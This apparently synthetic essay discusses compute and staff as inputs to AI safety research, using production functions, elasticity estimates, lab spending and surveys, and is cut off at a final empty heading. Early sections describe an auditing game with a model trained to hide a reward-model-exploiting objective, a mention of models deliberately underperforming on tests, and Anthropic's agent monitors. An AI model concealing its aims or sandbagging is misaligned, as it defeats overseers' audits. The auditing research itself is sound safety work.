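# Compute and Researchers as Inputs to AI Safety Research

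## What safety research is made from

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment, which tries to get a system to pursue the aims its developers intend; interpretability, which studies what happens inside a trained model; and evaluation, which tests what a model can do and how it behaves. Some of this work is mathematics or argument and needs little more than a researcher's time. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train a model, run it, alter it and look at what changes.

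Experimental work needs people, who supply ideas, code and judgement, and compute (computing power), which runs the experiments. Researchers usually measure compute in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or arithmetic operations. They also need models to study, often frontier models, which are the most capable at a given time. Only a handful of companies, called frontier labs, build these models.

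### One project from idea to result

A 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues used all of these inputs. Before a lab releases a model, its staff test it for bad behaviour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the assumption behind such tests, which is that existing techniques would catch a model with the wrong aims. Marks and colleagues checked this assumption with an "auditing game", in which they built a model with a bad aim and asked people who did not know the aim to find it.

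The red team, the group playing the adversary, began by deciding that its model should secretly try to exploit known biases in reward models. Developers often use a reward model in training to score another model's answers, and its biases lead it to score some features of an answer higher than a sensible person would. Choosing an aim that is bad enough to matter and specific enough for someone to find takes mostly researcher time.

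The red team then trained a language model to have the hidden objective and not to reveal it. This training used experimental compute, which goes into testing research ideas rather than into a lab's final training run of a new model or serving customers. Training the model to conceal its objective was necessary because, as *AuditBench* (2026), a later benchmark for auditing tools, points out, a model that readily reveals its hidden objective is trivial to detect and a poor stand-in for one that conceals it.

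Four teams of auditors then used several kinds of tool. In behavioural tests, they questioned the model and studied its answers, which takes inference compute (the compute that runs a trained model) and a good deal of human reading. Interpretability tools examine the numbers inside the model while it runs, so they require access to the model's internals as well as its text inputs and outputs. Some auditors also searched samples of the training data. The scarce inputs for that work are permission to see the data and the patience to go through it.

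Three of the four teams found the objective. The fourth lacked the training data, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports the successful teams had relied on heavily. With one model and four teams, the single failure could have been bad luck. But more compute alone probably would not have replaced the missing data, so the kind of access a team has is a separate input. *AuditBench* mentions a related result from another auditing game, in which text-only access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

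The design also needs new auditors for every repeat, because auditors who have learned the answer cannot audit the same model blind again. *AuditBench* extended the idea by training a range of models with different hidden behaviours and different degrees of resistance to questioning, so that researchers could compare auditing tools on the same models. Each added behaviour or training method requires more training, so this broader test took more compute than the original game, which relied on a few groups of skilled people and one target model.

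### Three uses for the same chips

Inside a frontier lab, a project like this competes for its chips. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, sorts a lab's compute into three uses. Serving customers means running finished models for the people and businesses that pay to use them. Capability research is the effort to make the next models more able, both by training them and by trying out new techniques. Safety research tries to reduce the harm that any of these models might do. In Gan's notation the shares for capability research, safety research and customers are x, s and i, and

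x + s + i = 1.

He assumes a starting split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. If safety's share rises from 5 to 10 percent, the other two shares must fall by a combined five points.

The equation holds because an hour of chip time can be used only once. An hour spent answering customers cannot also be used to train the target model for an auditing game, and it cannot be stored for later. Economists call a good rival when using it for one purpose prevents its use for another. Research findings are not rival, so once Marks and colleagues had shown that auditors can uncover a hidden objective, every lab could use the result at once.

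Rivalry would matter less if labs had idle chips. Gan quotes the registration statement that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, filed before selling shares to the public. It describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" for which demand has historically exceeded capacity. Extra compute for safety therefore has to come from another use, which could mean cutting services to customers now or slowing capability research. In Gan's model, a lab that halves its research share takes only 4.1 months longer to complete 18 months of development, partly because its stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime.

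The three-way split is a simplification. In its filing, Anthropic also lists internal use as a purpose and warns that it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, so chips are not perfectly interchangeable. Under the equation, a chip-hour can still have more than one kind of result. An experiment on making a model follow instructions more faithfully can produce both a safer model and a more useful product. The extent to which safety work also makes AI systems more capable is called capability spillover. Because of it, someone has to decide which category to count an experiment's chip-hours under.

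### What one more chip or researcher adds

A production function is a formula that gives output from the amounts of each input. A simple one comes from a debate about how fast AI research at Anthropic has sped up. Researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work, and compute without researchers has nothing worth running, as Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the relation between them. To express it in numbers he borrows a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

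software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Software progress here means better methods for building AI, and labour may be human or AI. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical team. Output is indexed to 100 for ten researchers with one unit of compute.

| Units of compute | Output, 10 researchers | Gain from the last unit | Output, 20 researchers | Gain from the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
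| 1 | 100 | – | 146 | – |
| 2 | 137 | 37 | 200 | 54 |
| 3 | 164 | 27 | 240 | 40 |
| 4 | 187 | 23 | 273 | 33 |

The "gain" columns show the marginal product of compute, which is the extra output from one more unit of compute with the number of researchers fixed. For ten researchers, it falls from 37 to 27 to 23 as compute increases. Returns diminish because a team runs its most promising experiments first, and adding chips doesn't give the researchers new ideas or more time to interpret the results.

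For safety teams, the more important pattern in the table is that the value of extra compute depends on how many researchers there are to use it, and the value of extra researchers depends on how much compute they have. The second unit of compute adds 37 for a team of ten and 54 for a team of twenty. Ten extra researchers add 46 to a team with one unit of compute and 86 to a team with four.

The numbers are less reliable than the pattern. Greenblatt's formula describes AI research in general, and applying it to safety research is a guess. The formula's form also sets in advance how easily one input can replace the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

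Gan gives a formula specifically for safety research. He assumes that half of a lab's safety learning continues without dedicated compute, for instance through study of models it has already released, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Raising that share from 5 to 10 percent then adds about 21 percent to the pace of learning. The next five points add about 16 percent of the original pace, and the five after that about 13. In the table, the same doubling of compute with staff held constant adds 37 percent. Both figures rest on assumptions, so the gap between them is not a finding about how safety differs from other research. Gan's formula suits his question, which is where safety compute should come from, but it has no term for researchers, so it gives the same pace of learning however many people work on safety.

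### Chips and people, and the money spent on them

Most public figures about these inputs are in dollars. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The annual rate of spending rose roughly ninetyfold, but the amount of computing the company could do may have grown by a different factor, because the price of a chip-hour and the work a chip does in an hour both change. Similarly, a lab that doubles its researchers' pay doubles its spending on them without necessarily gaining any hours of research.

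Physical measures avoid this problem, though they are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI converted the total data-centre power capacity that OpenAI had disclosed into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit for comparing compute. This is an estimate of the total and does not show how much of it any safety team can use.

Dollar figures are still useful for showing proportions. In its breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference. The estimate is based on press reports of the company's own late-year projections. It leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else, so research compute cost more than the entire payroll. This doesn't mean that compute contributed more than people did, because a cheap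 input can have a higher marginal product than an expensive one.

Epoch AI compared several companies and found that final training runs, which produce the models the public uses, account for a small fraction of spending on research and development compute. Most of the spending goes to experiments and other development work. A safety team that wants chips for an experiment therefore competes mainly with other people's experiments, and only occasionally with a giant training run.

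### Research and the running of safeguards

Labs also use compute to monitor and control existing models. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures Anthropic released in September, describes two such systems. One inspects what AI agents (models that do long tasks on their own) are about to do, and blocks or changes dangerous actions. In August 2026 Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions and found that this system had blocked about one in 47,000. The other system reviews agents' finished work. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a further check, and the 50 or so most urgent go to human reviewers.

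Running a monitor is safety work but not safety research. It protects against immediate harm, and checking the next billion decisions takes more compute. Research produces knowledge that a lab can keep using. Building a better monitor is research, and so is studying what it catches. If a lab reported the compute for monitoring and research as one total, its "safety compute" would rise whenever its agents did more work, even in a month when its researchers learned nothing.

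Some proposals for public accounting separate monitoring from research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Romeo Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that labs log the chip-hours behind every workload, and their sample log labels monitoring separately from research and inference. The separation will never be perfect, because monitoring models in use also produces lessons about safety. Gan has such lessons in mind when he supposes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute.

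### Headcount and compute as signs of effort

People who want to know how seriously a lab takes safety tend to ask how many researchers work on it or how much compute they get. Anthropic has begun to publish how much compute it gives safety research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers compute allocation as one of three measures the public can use to follow AI development, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate for one week of that month. According to IT之家, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share does not directly show how much effort goes into safety overall.

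The caveat is fair, but headcount needs one just as much. One lab in the table has twenty safety researchers and one unit of compute, and another has ten researchers and two units. The first lab is making twice the effort of the second if we measure by headcount, but half if we measure by compute. Greenblatt's formula puts their output at 146 and 137, a difference of about 7 percent. If chips and people replace each other less readily than his exponents imply, both labs are wasting resources, because the first has researchers waiting for chips and the second has more chips than its researchers can keep busy.

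## Whether compute and researchers are complements or substitutes

Greenblatt's formula sets the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers in advance. That value matters a lot for a safety team whose chip allocation grows tenfold while its headcount stays the same, though it makes no difference when compute and staff grow at the same rate.

Economists write the elasticity of substitution as σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits the team's output however much it has of the other. When σ is close to zero, the team needs them in almost fixed proportions, as a haulage firm needs lorries and drivers. Formally, if researchers' pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of a chip-hour, σ is the percentage by which a lab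 would increase its compute per researcher to produce the same output at the lowest cost.

### The constant-elasticity formula

A production function with σ written into it is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

Y = [aC^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Y is output, C is compute and L is researchers' labour. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters at the starting mix. The exponent ρ (rho) carries the same information as σ in a form that is easier to calculate with, so that σ = 2 corresponds to ρ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5 to ρ = −1. At σ = 1 the exponent is zero and the formula would mean dividing by zero, but as ρ approaches zero the function approaches

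Y = C^a × L^(1−a),

which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. Greenblatt's formula is a Cobb-Douglas function with a = 0.45.

Doubling both inputs doubles output at any σ, but the effect of increasing only one depends on σ. With one unit of each input and a still at 0.45, Y = 1. If compute then grows tenfold and staff stays the same, output rises to (0.45 × √10 + 0.55)², or about 3.9, at σ = 2. At σ = 0.5, it rises to 1/(0.45 × 0.1 + 0.55), or about 1.7.

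| σ | Output with 10 times the compute | Output with 100 times the compute | Ceiling | Value of one more chip at 10 times the compute (before = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 | 25.5 | none | 62 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 7.9 | none | 28 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3 |

At σ = 0.5, the compute term shrinks towards zero as compute grows, so the labour term caps output at 1/0.55, or about 1.8 times its starting level. Tenfold compute takes the team most of the way to that ceiling, and further growth depends almost entirely on hiring. The team also loses the most output when compute is cut. If it loses nine-tenths of its chips, it keeps 20 percent of its output, compared with 35 percent at σ = 1 and 48 percent at σ = 2.

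In everyday speech, people often call two things complementary when each makes the other more useful. Compute and researchers are complementary in this sense in every row of the table. Even at σ = 2, ten times as much compute roughly doubles what an extra researcher adds. So a researcher's report of getting more done with more chips doesn't show whether σ is above or below 1. The cases differ in how fast extra chips lose their value when the number of researchers stays fixed, as the last column shows.

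### What four labs paid for chips and people

Tamay Besiroglu, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson made an early attempt to estimate a production function for deep learning, using two computer-vision tasks. They found that this research depended notably more on capital, which includes compute, than traditional research does. This finding is mostly about the weight a. A field can depend heavily on compute and still be able to replace some of it with researchers.

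The main evidence on σ comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025). In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, they ask whether AI systems that improve AI research would stall for lack of chips, which depends on σ. They gathered 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, on OpenAI (2016 to 2024), DeepMind (2014 to 2024), Anthropic (2022 to 2024) and the Chinese lab DeepSeek (2023 to 2024).

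Their method turns the price definition of σ around. If a lab picks the cheapest mix of inputs, then

ln(C/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant,

where w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. Plotting compute per employee against the relative price of labour, both on logarithmic scales, should give a line whose slope is σ. Whitfill and Wu allowed each company its own constant, so that lasting differences between labs would not affect the slope. They found a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Taken at face value, a lab facing a doubling of wages relative to compute prices would use about six times as much compute per employee. The inputs would be strong substitutes.

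They then replaced the compute input with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so convincing experiments may have to grow along with frontier models. The number of experiments is the lab's research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its models, times a factor for how well it can extrapolate from smaller runs. A lab that can learn the same thing from runs a thousandth of the size can do a thousand times as many experiments. With this input, the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments are close to perfect complements.

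### Why counting experiments reverses the answer

One set of accounts can support both results, as a hypothetical lab shows. Over several years, its wages double and the price of compute falls by four-fifths, so labour becomes ten times as expensive relative to compute. Headcount grows tenfold and research compute grows 4,000-fold. Compute per employee therefore rises 400-fold, and the ratio of compute spending to wage spending rises 40-fold. The lab has shifted spending towards the input that became cheaper, as a firm does when it can substitute one input for the other. The implied σ is log 400 / log 10, or 2.6.

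Now suppose that the training run of the lab's best model also grew 4,000-fold. The lab can afford the same number of near-frontier experiments as before, but each costs 800 times as much, or 400 times as much relative to wages. Its spending on experiments relative to employees has still risen fortyfold despite the higher price, which makes sense only if the lab could not do without them. The lab now runs a tenth as many experiments per employee, so the implied σ is log 10 / log 400, or about 0.4.

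The dispute is about the scale of computation researchers need. If computation is useful at any scale, chips became cheaper and labs substituted towards them. If only runs near the size of the best models can settle a research question, those runs became much more expensive and labs paid the higher price.

Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. The data are better for raw compute. But if raw compute were the right input, adding training-run size to the regression should not have changed the estimate, and it did. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a reason to take frontier experiments seriously. Many improvements help little at small scale but a lot at large scale. In his made-up example, a change to a model's architecture makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and four times as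 efficient in one of 10^25, so a lab that tested it only on the small run might well drop it.

But the estimate for frontier experiments has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent one-third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio moved. The same series also appears on both sides of the equation, so the very close fit they report (an R² of 0.98) is less impressive than it looks. The one-third figure is itself doubtful, given Epoch AI's finding that final training runs take only a small fraction of research and development compute. A wrong ratio would distort the estimate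 only if the true ratio drifted, because a constant error would be absorbed into the constant term.

The result for raw compute is not solid either. The estimate of σ stays above 1 when Whitfill and Wu drop 2024 (2.64) or use only DeepMind's data (2.30). Restricting the data to 2020 onwards gives 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with σ = 1. When they calculate compute prices differently, the estimate drops to 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10. They call the results of their checks "qualitatively similar", but 0.89 suggests that compute and researchers are complements rather than substitutes, or roughly at the boundary given the standard error. The estimates for frontier experiments stay near or below zero in every check, but they all rely on the same assumption about the ratio, or a similar one.

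Whitfill and Wu list further problems. Four companies over a few years are a small sample, and most of the variation comes from all of them scaling up at once. Wages and compute could also rise together for reasons unrelated to substitution, such as researchers becoming better at using chips. Whitfill and Wu used local wage levels to get around this and got similar results (2.77 and 0.13). They do not separate researchers from sales or operations staff in their headcounts, and they treat all labour as equally skilled. Market prices may also be a poor measure of what these companies paid, since some got chips through partnerships with cloud providers and much of their staff's pay comes as shares.

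σ for AI research could plausibly lie anywhere from near zero to about 2.5. Labs both try many ideas on small models and rerun the promising ones at larger scale, so an intermediate value seems more likely than either extreme.

### Anthropic's faster progress

In August 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

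The evidence that remains public centres on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of it.

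These numbers bear on σ because AI assistance mainly adds labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much labour it would take to double overall progress through software. Progress also comes from bigger training runs, so software progress would have to run perhaps two to three times as fast. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour and experimental compute have equal weight. Labour's exponent is then one-half, so effective labour must grow by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at about ten times today. Anthropic staff, in informal self-reports, put it at about twelve.

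If Cotra had used σ = 0.5 with the same equal weights, no amount of labour would have been enough for most of that range, because labour can speed up software progress by at most a factor of two while experimental compute stays on its old path. So if Anthropic did speed up its software progress by more than that, either σ is above 0.5 at those weights or experimental compute also grew faster.

Tadepalli thinks it did. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but experimental compute is separate, and a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Under any formula with constant returns to scale, what one more chip adds to output depends only on the amount of compute per unit of labour. If AI doubles a research team's effective labour, that ratio halves, and if the price of chips hasn't changed, the lab should double its compute to restore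 it.

With Greenblatt's exponents, doubling labour multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and doubling compute multiplies it by 2^0.45, or 1.37. Doubling both doubles progress. On a logarithmic scale, where the two contributions add up, labour accounts for 55 percent of the increase and compute for 45 percent. Multiplying the 80 percent that METR attributes to AI by labour's 55 percent share leaves 44 percent for AI itself, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the true share is under half.

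Tadepalli's argument is weakest where it moves from Anthropic having an incentive to scale up experiments to Anthropic having done so. Anthropic's total compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, as You found, so it certainly had new chips to allocate. But that figure covers every use, and fast growth began well before the acceleration. In a company with no spare chips, each additional chip moved to experiments also displaces more valuable work than the last. Anthropic would then have scaled up experiments less than Tadepalli supposes, and more of the credit would go back to AI.

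Part of the disagreement is about what it means to credit AI with the speed-up. If Anthropic added chips only because AI had given its researchers more to test, then neither increase would have happened without AI, and a figure near 80 percent is a sensible estimate of how much of the speed-up AI caused. The 44 percent figure covers only the part that AI would have produced with no change in experimental compute. For a safety team, this narrower figure is often the practical one. If its researchers gain the same tools as their colleagues in capability research but its chip allocation stays fixed, the safety team speeds up by a factor of 1.46, while the capability researchers speed up by a factor of 2.

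METR's report finds no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the report's analysis of bottlenecks, which makes this finding hard to interpret. A lab can be free of a compute bottleneck because compute and labour are substitutes, or because it keeps buying enough compute.

### Where 0.55 and 0.45 come from

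Greenblatt proposed the exponents in an appendix to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post questioning how to interpret a productivity figure that Anthropic had published. He argues that the exponents should add up to one because research would go X times faster if everyone at a lab worked X times faster and had X times the experimental compute. The split between the exponents is his judgement. He finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, whichever input gets the larger one, and expects the formula to hold only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. He also offers arguments, but no measurements, for choosing Cobb-Douglas over a function with a lower σ.

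Tadepalli's result depends on where in this range labour's exponent falls. The same calculation attributes 56 percent of the acceleration to AI if the exponent is 0.7, and 24 percent if it is 0.3. AI's share falls below half only if the exponent is under about 0.63. Tadepalli maintains that his headline result doesn't depend on Greenblatt's particular equation, and labs' spending gives some support for a low exponent. Under Cobb-Douglas, a lab that minimises costs divides its budget between the inputs in proportion to their exponents. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's spending in 2025 would then put labour's exponent at 0.41 at most, with everything outside compute counted as pay. An exponent of 0.41 would cut AI's share to a third. However, the estimate may not count equity pay at its full value, and equity could be a large part of the cost of senior AI researchers.

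Greenblatt also uses "labour" in a specific sense, to mean the same people working faster at everything, which he calls serial acceleration. Hiring more people of the same quality is parallel, and he considers it much less useful because a larger team has to divide up the work and keep everyone informed. The hypothetical safety team that went from ten researchers to twenty would therefore gain less than the 46 percent that the formula gives when one uses headcount as labour. A safety lead choosing between new hires and new chips should value the hires less than the formula implies, though Greenblatt doesn't say by how much.

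### What is different about safety research

None of these numbers comes from safety research. Whitfill and Wu studied whole companies, and METR and Tadepalli studied the pace of capability progress. None of them estimates σ for safety work, so any claim about its value has to rest on what that work is like.

Anthropic's remark that safety research usually needs less compute is about the weight a and is compatible with any σ. Suppose a is 0.2 for safety instead of 0.45, with σ = 0.5 in both cases. Ten times the compute then multiplies output by only 1.2, and losing nine-tenths of the compute leaves 36 percent of output instead of 20 percent. Changes in compute in either direction affect the team's output less, even though compute and researchers are just as complementary.

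One argument for a higher σ is that a safety group can choose projects to suit the inputs it has. A group that is short of chips can move people to theory, to reading transcripts, or to experiments on small models that others have already trained. A group with chips to spare can train many variants of a model instead of arguing over which one to train. Each project may need its inputs in rigid proportions, but the group can change its mix of projects, which makes σ higher for the group than for any single project. Changing the mix takes time, so σ should also be higher over two years than over two months. Capability researchers can do some of this too, but they depend more on frontier models, because an improvement that fails in the largest models is of little use to their employer. Much safety work can use a model far smaller than the best to produce a lasting result about how a training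 method goes wrong.

A good argument on the other side is that safety researchers often lack a score that a computer can calculate. Capability researchers often have one, such as an error rate, so a lab can run a thousand variants and keep the best instead of relying on a researcher to choose carefully. In the auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran, compute could not have replaced a person who recognised that a model's odd habits pointed to a hidden aim. Where success depends on that kind of human judgement, σ is low, at least until AI systems can supply it.

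Some safety questions also concern only the most capable models, such as whether a model can detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. For these questions, the relevant input is near-frontier experiments, so Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate is the natural one to apply.

My reading of these arguments would be wrong to report as a number, but they do point somewhere.

A safety group can compensate fairly well for missing chips by using more people, but much less well for missing people by using more chips. The CES function matches this pattern most closely with a low weight on compute (a) and an elasticity of substitution (σ) somewhat below 1. If a is 0.2 and σ is 0.5, a team that loses 90 percent of its compute keeps 36 percent of its output, while one that loses 90 percent of its people keeps 12 percent.

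### How to measure σ

Better records from the labs would help most quickly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that experimental compute could be a bottleneck if it strongly complements AI capability. They would like AI companies to publish how fast algorithms are improving inside the labs, how much of that progress comes from AI, and how research spending divides between people, data, experimental compute and inference compute used for research. The spending breakdown would replace the one-third assumption with real figures, and a few years of it from several labs would show whether the number of near-frontier experiments per researcher has fallen. Anthropic already includes compute allocation among its public measurements, but estimating σ also requires matching staff figures over time.

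Spending records show only what labs chose, and those choices can be mistaken or constrained. Whitfill and Wu therefore plan randomised trials, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also calls for experiments. In the simplest design, a lab would randomly assign different compute budgets to similar teams and compare their results. The budgets would need to differ widely. With a = 0.45, doubling a team's compute raises output by 41 percent at σ = 2, by 37 percent at σ = 1 and by 29 percent at σ = 0.5, and no one can measure research output precisely enough to tell these apart with a handful of teams. A tenfold increase makes the differences clear, multiplying output by 3.9, 2.8 and 1.7 respectively. Few labs would do that for their largest capability teams, but they might be able to afford it for a small safety team.

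Surveys of managers are cheaper. In a piece published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggested that an outside party ask employees, managers and leaders at AI companies how much AI speeds up their work, using careful definitions and preferably choosing people who have thought about the question. The same party could ask a manager how many chip-hours would make up for losing one researcher, and then how many it would take if the team had twice the compute. If the second answer is 1.4 times the first, σ is about 2. If it is twice the first, σ is 1, and if it is four times the first, σ is 0.5. Managers make trades like this whenever they plan a budget, but their answers about mixes they have never worked with would be guesses.

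Safety research usually lacks a way to score results, but a set of models with known hidden behaviours, like the one behind *AuditBench*, would provide one. Researchers could vary the number of auditors and the compute each team gets, then count how many of the behaviours each team finds. The auditors would be the main expense, since every repeat needs new ones.

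## What it means for a safety team to be short of compute

A usable definition is that a safety team is short of compute if moving a dollar from salaries to compute would raise its output, and short of people if moving a dollar the other way would. If neither move would help, the team has the best mix its budget allows, however small the budget. The definition compares the two inputs because nearly every research team would get more done with more chips or more people.

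In symbols, a team is short of compute when

MP_C / r > MP_L / w,

where MP_C and MP_L are the marginal products of compute and labour, r is the price of a chip-hour and w is the price of an hour of a researcher's time. Economists often call a constraint binding whenever loosening it would raise output at all. By that looser standard, almost every team is short of everything.

The condition is easier to apply in percentages. If 1 percent more compute raises output by e_C percent, and 1 percent more staff raises it by e_L percent, the team is short of compute when

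compute spending / pay < e_C / e_L.

A team that spends $5 million a year on pay and $1 million on compute has a compute-to-pay ratio of 0.2. With Greenblatt's exponents the threshold is 0.45/0.55, or 0.82, so the team is well short of compute, and moving $100,000 from pay to compute would raise its output by about 3 percent. If the exponent on compute were only a tenth of the exponent on staff, the threshold would be 0.1 and the same transfer would lower output by about 1 percent. The team's spending is the same in both cases, so judging whether it is short of compute also requires an estimate of what each input adds to output.

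### Other problems that look like a compute shortage

A group with hardly any money lacks both compute and researchers, but it may still have the right mix of the two. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs (the chips that run most AI work) at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Universities therefore have little compute, but their research groups are short of it in the strict sense only if they would give up part of a salary to get more.

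Lack of permission is a different problem, because a team can't fix it by moving money within its budget. The auditing team without the training data had this problem, and so does an outside group that has money to spare but can't look inside a closed model.

Inside a frontier lab, a safety lead may not be able to cancel a hire and spend the salary on chips that other teams are already using. The definition still works as a thought experiment, but a chip-hour should be priced at what it would have been worth elsewhere in the lab.

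### What the usual signs can show

A refused request for compute is weak evidence of a shortage if the safety team isn't charged for chips, because the team then has a reason to keep asking until another chip-hour would be useless. People who argue that a lab starves its safety staff of compute often cite refusals, like those that members of OpenAI's former Superalignment team reported. A lack of refusals doesn't prove much either, because researchers stop proposing experiments that they expect managers to turn down. An offer to give up a staff position in exchange for more compute would be much better evidence of a shortage than a refusal.

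Idle chips are better evidence that a team has enough compute. If a team leaves a third of its allocation unused month after month, more chips probably won't help it. Still, the team may be saving the unused chips for one large run, or its software may be unable to use them. In a February 2025 hiring post, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team explains that running a job across many chips makes the software more complicated and harder to use. The team also says that where compute is a large part of spending, companies will sacrifice some researcher time to use it efficiently. If chips sit idle because a team lacks an engineer to make the software work with them, that is a sign that the team is short of people.

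Queues for compute mostly measure delay. Suppose a researcher needs ten four-hour runs and must see the result of each before designing the next. The runs take 40 hours of machine time, but with a 20-hour wait before each, the work takes ten days. It uses the same number of chip-hours with or without the waits. How much working time the researcher loses depends on whether they have something else useful to do while waiting. A lab could shorten the waits by adding chips or by letting short jobs go first.

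Asking a team whether it would rather have twice the compute or twice the staff can hide a shortage of compute, because the question ignores cost. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the staff of the $5 million team adds 46 percent to its output and doubling its compute adds 37 percent, so the team should answer "staff". But the extra staff cost $5 million and the extra compute costs $1 million, so compute adds four times as much output per million dollars. The team is therefore short of compute even though its answer was truthful. Asking how it would spend another $100,000 avoids this problem.

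### CSET's survey of AI researchers

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, asked AI researchers in the United States a question of this kind in June and July 2022. Its report *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023) presents the results. *Resource Democratization*, a conference paper by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), analyses the same survey, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

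The researchers gathered email addresses for 27,172 authors of papers in leading AI journals and conferences and for 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry. Fewer than 2 percent responded, 410 of them completely and 123 partially. Of those who finished, 67 percent worked in universities and 29 percent in industry.

| Question | People | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to the success of the respondent's most significant project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
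| First spending priority if the project's budget doubled | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |

The importance ratings are weak evidence of shortages, since talent can be essential to a project that already has plenty of it. The budget question is more useful because it is about money. The answers suggest that most of these researchers would have put their next dollar into people. The question isn't quite the same as the dollar test, though, because someone who would hire first might spend the rest of a doubled budget on chips.

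CSET also asked how often shortages had changed respondents' plans over the previous two years. A shortage of compute tended to change projects more than stop them. While 76 percent of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project for lack of compute, 43 percent had never rejected one for that reason. Respondents rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. Gelles and colleagues found no significant difference between compute and researchers as reasons for revising projects.

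Some of the adjustment to scarce compute happens when researchers choose their projects. One respondent wrote of "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked" and added that there were several lifetimes' worth of them. A researcher who chooses this way will never report rejecting a project for lack of compute. Whether this counts as a constraint depends on how good the avoided projects would have been, which the respondent may not know.

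A minority of respondents had a different problem that doesn't show up in the averages. The more GPU-hours respondents had used on their most compute-intensive project, the more they worried about having enough compute in future, and academics at the top of the range worried most. Gelles and colleagues suggest one explanation is that people who like large experiments move into areas that need them. If so, they warn, handing out compute broadly could widen the gap between heavy and light users.

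The sample is small for a list that long, though CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, the public archive of the survey materials, records that adding 47 responses gathered through personal networks left the core results unchanged. The survey's date is a bigger concern, because CSET ran it months before ChatGPT came out. Only 40 percent of respondents strongly agreed that compute would drive the next decade's progress, while 59 percent strongly agreed that it had driven the previous decade's. The largest labs have since spent as if compute would keep driving progress. CSET also did not single out safety researchers, so applying its results to them assumes they resemble other AI researchers of 2022. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that there is no public answer to how far compute is the bottleneck even for frontier AI research in general.

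### Accounts from safety researchers since 2025

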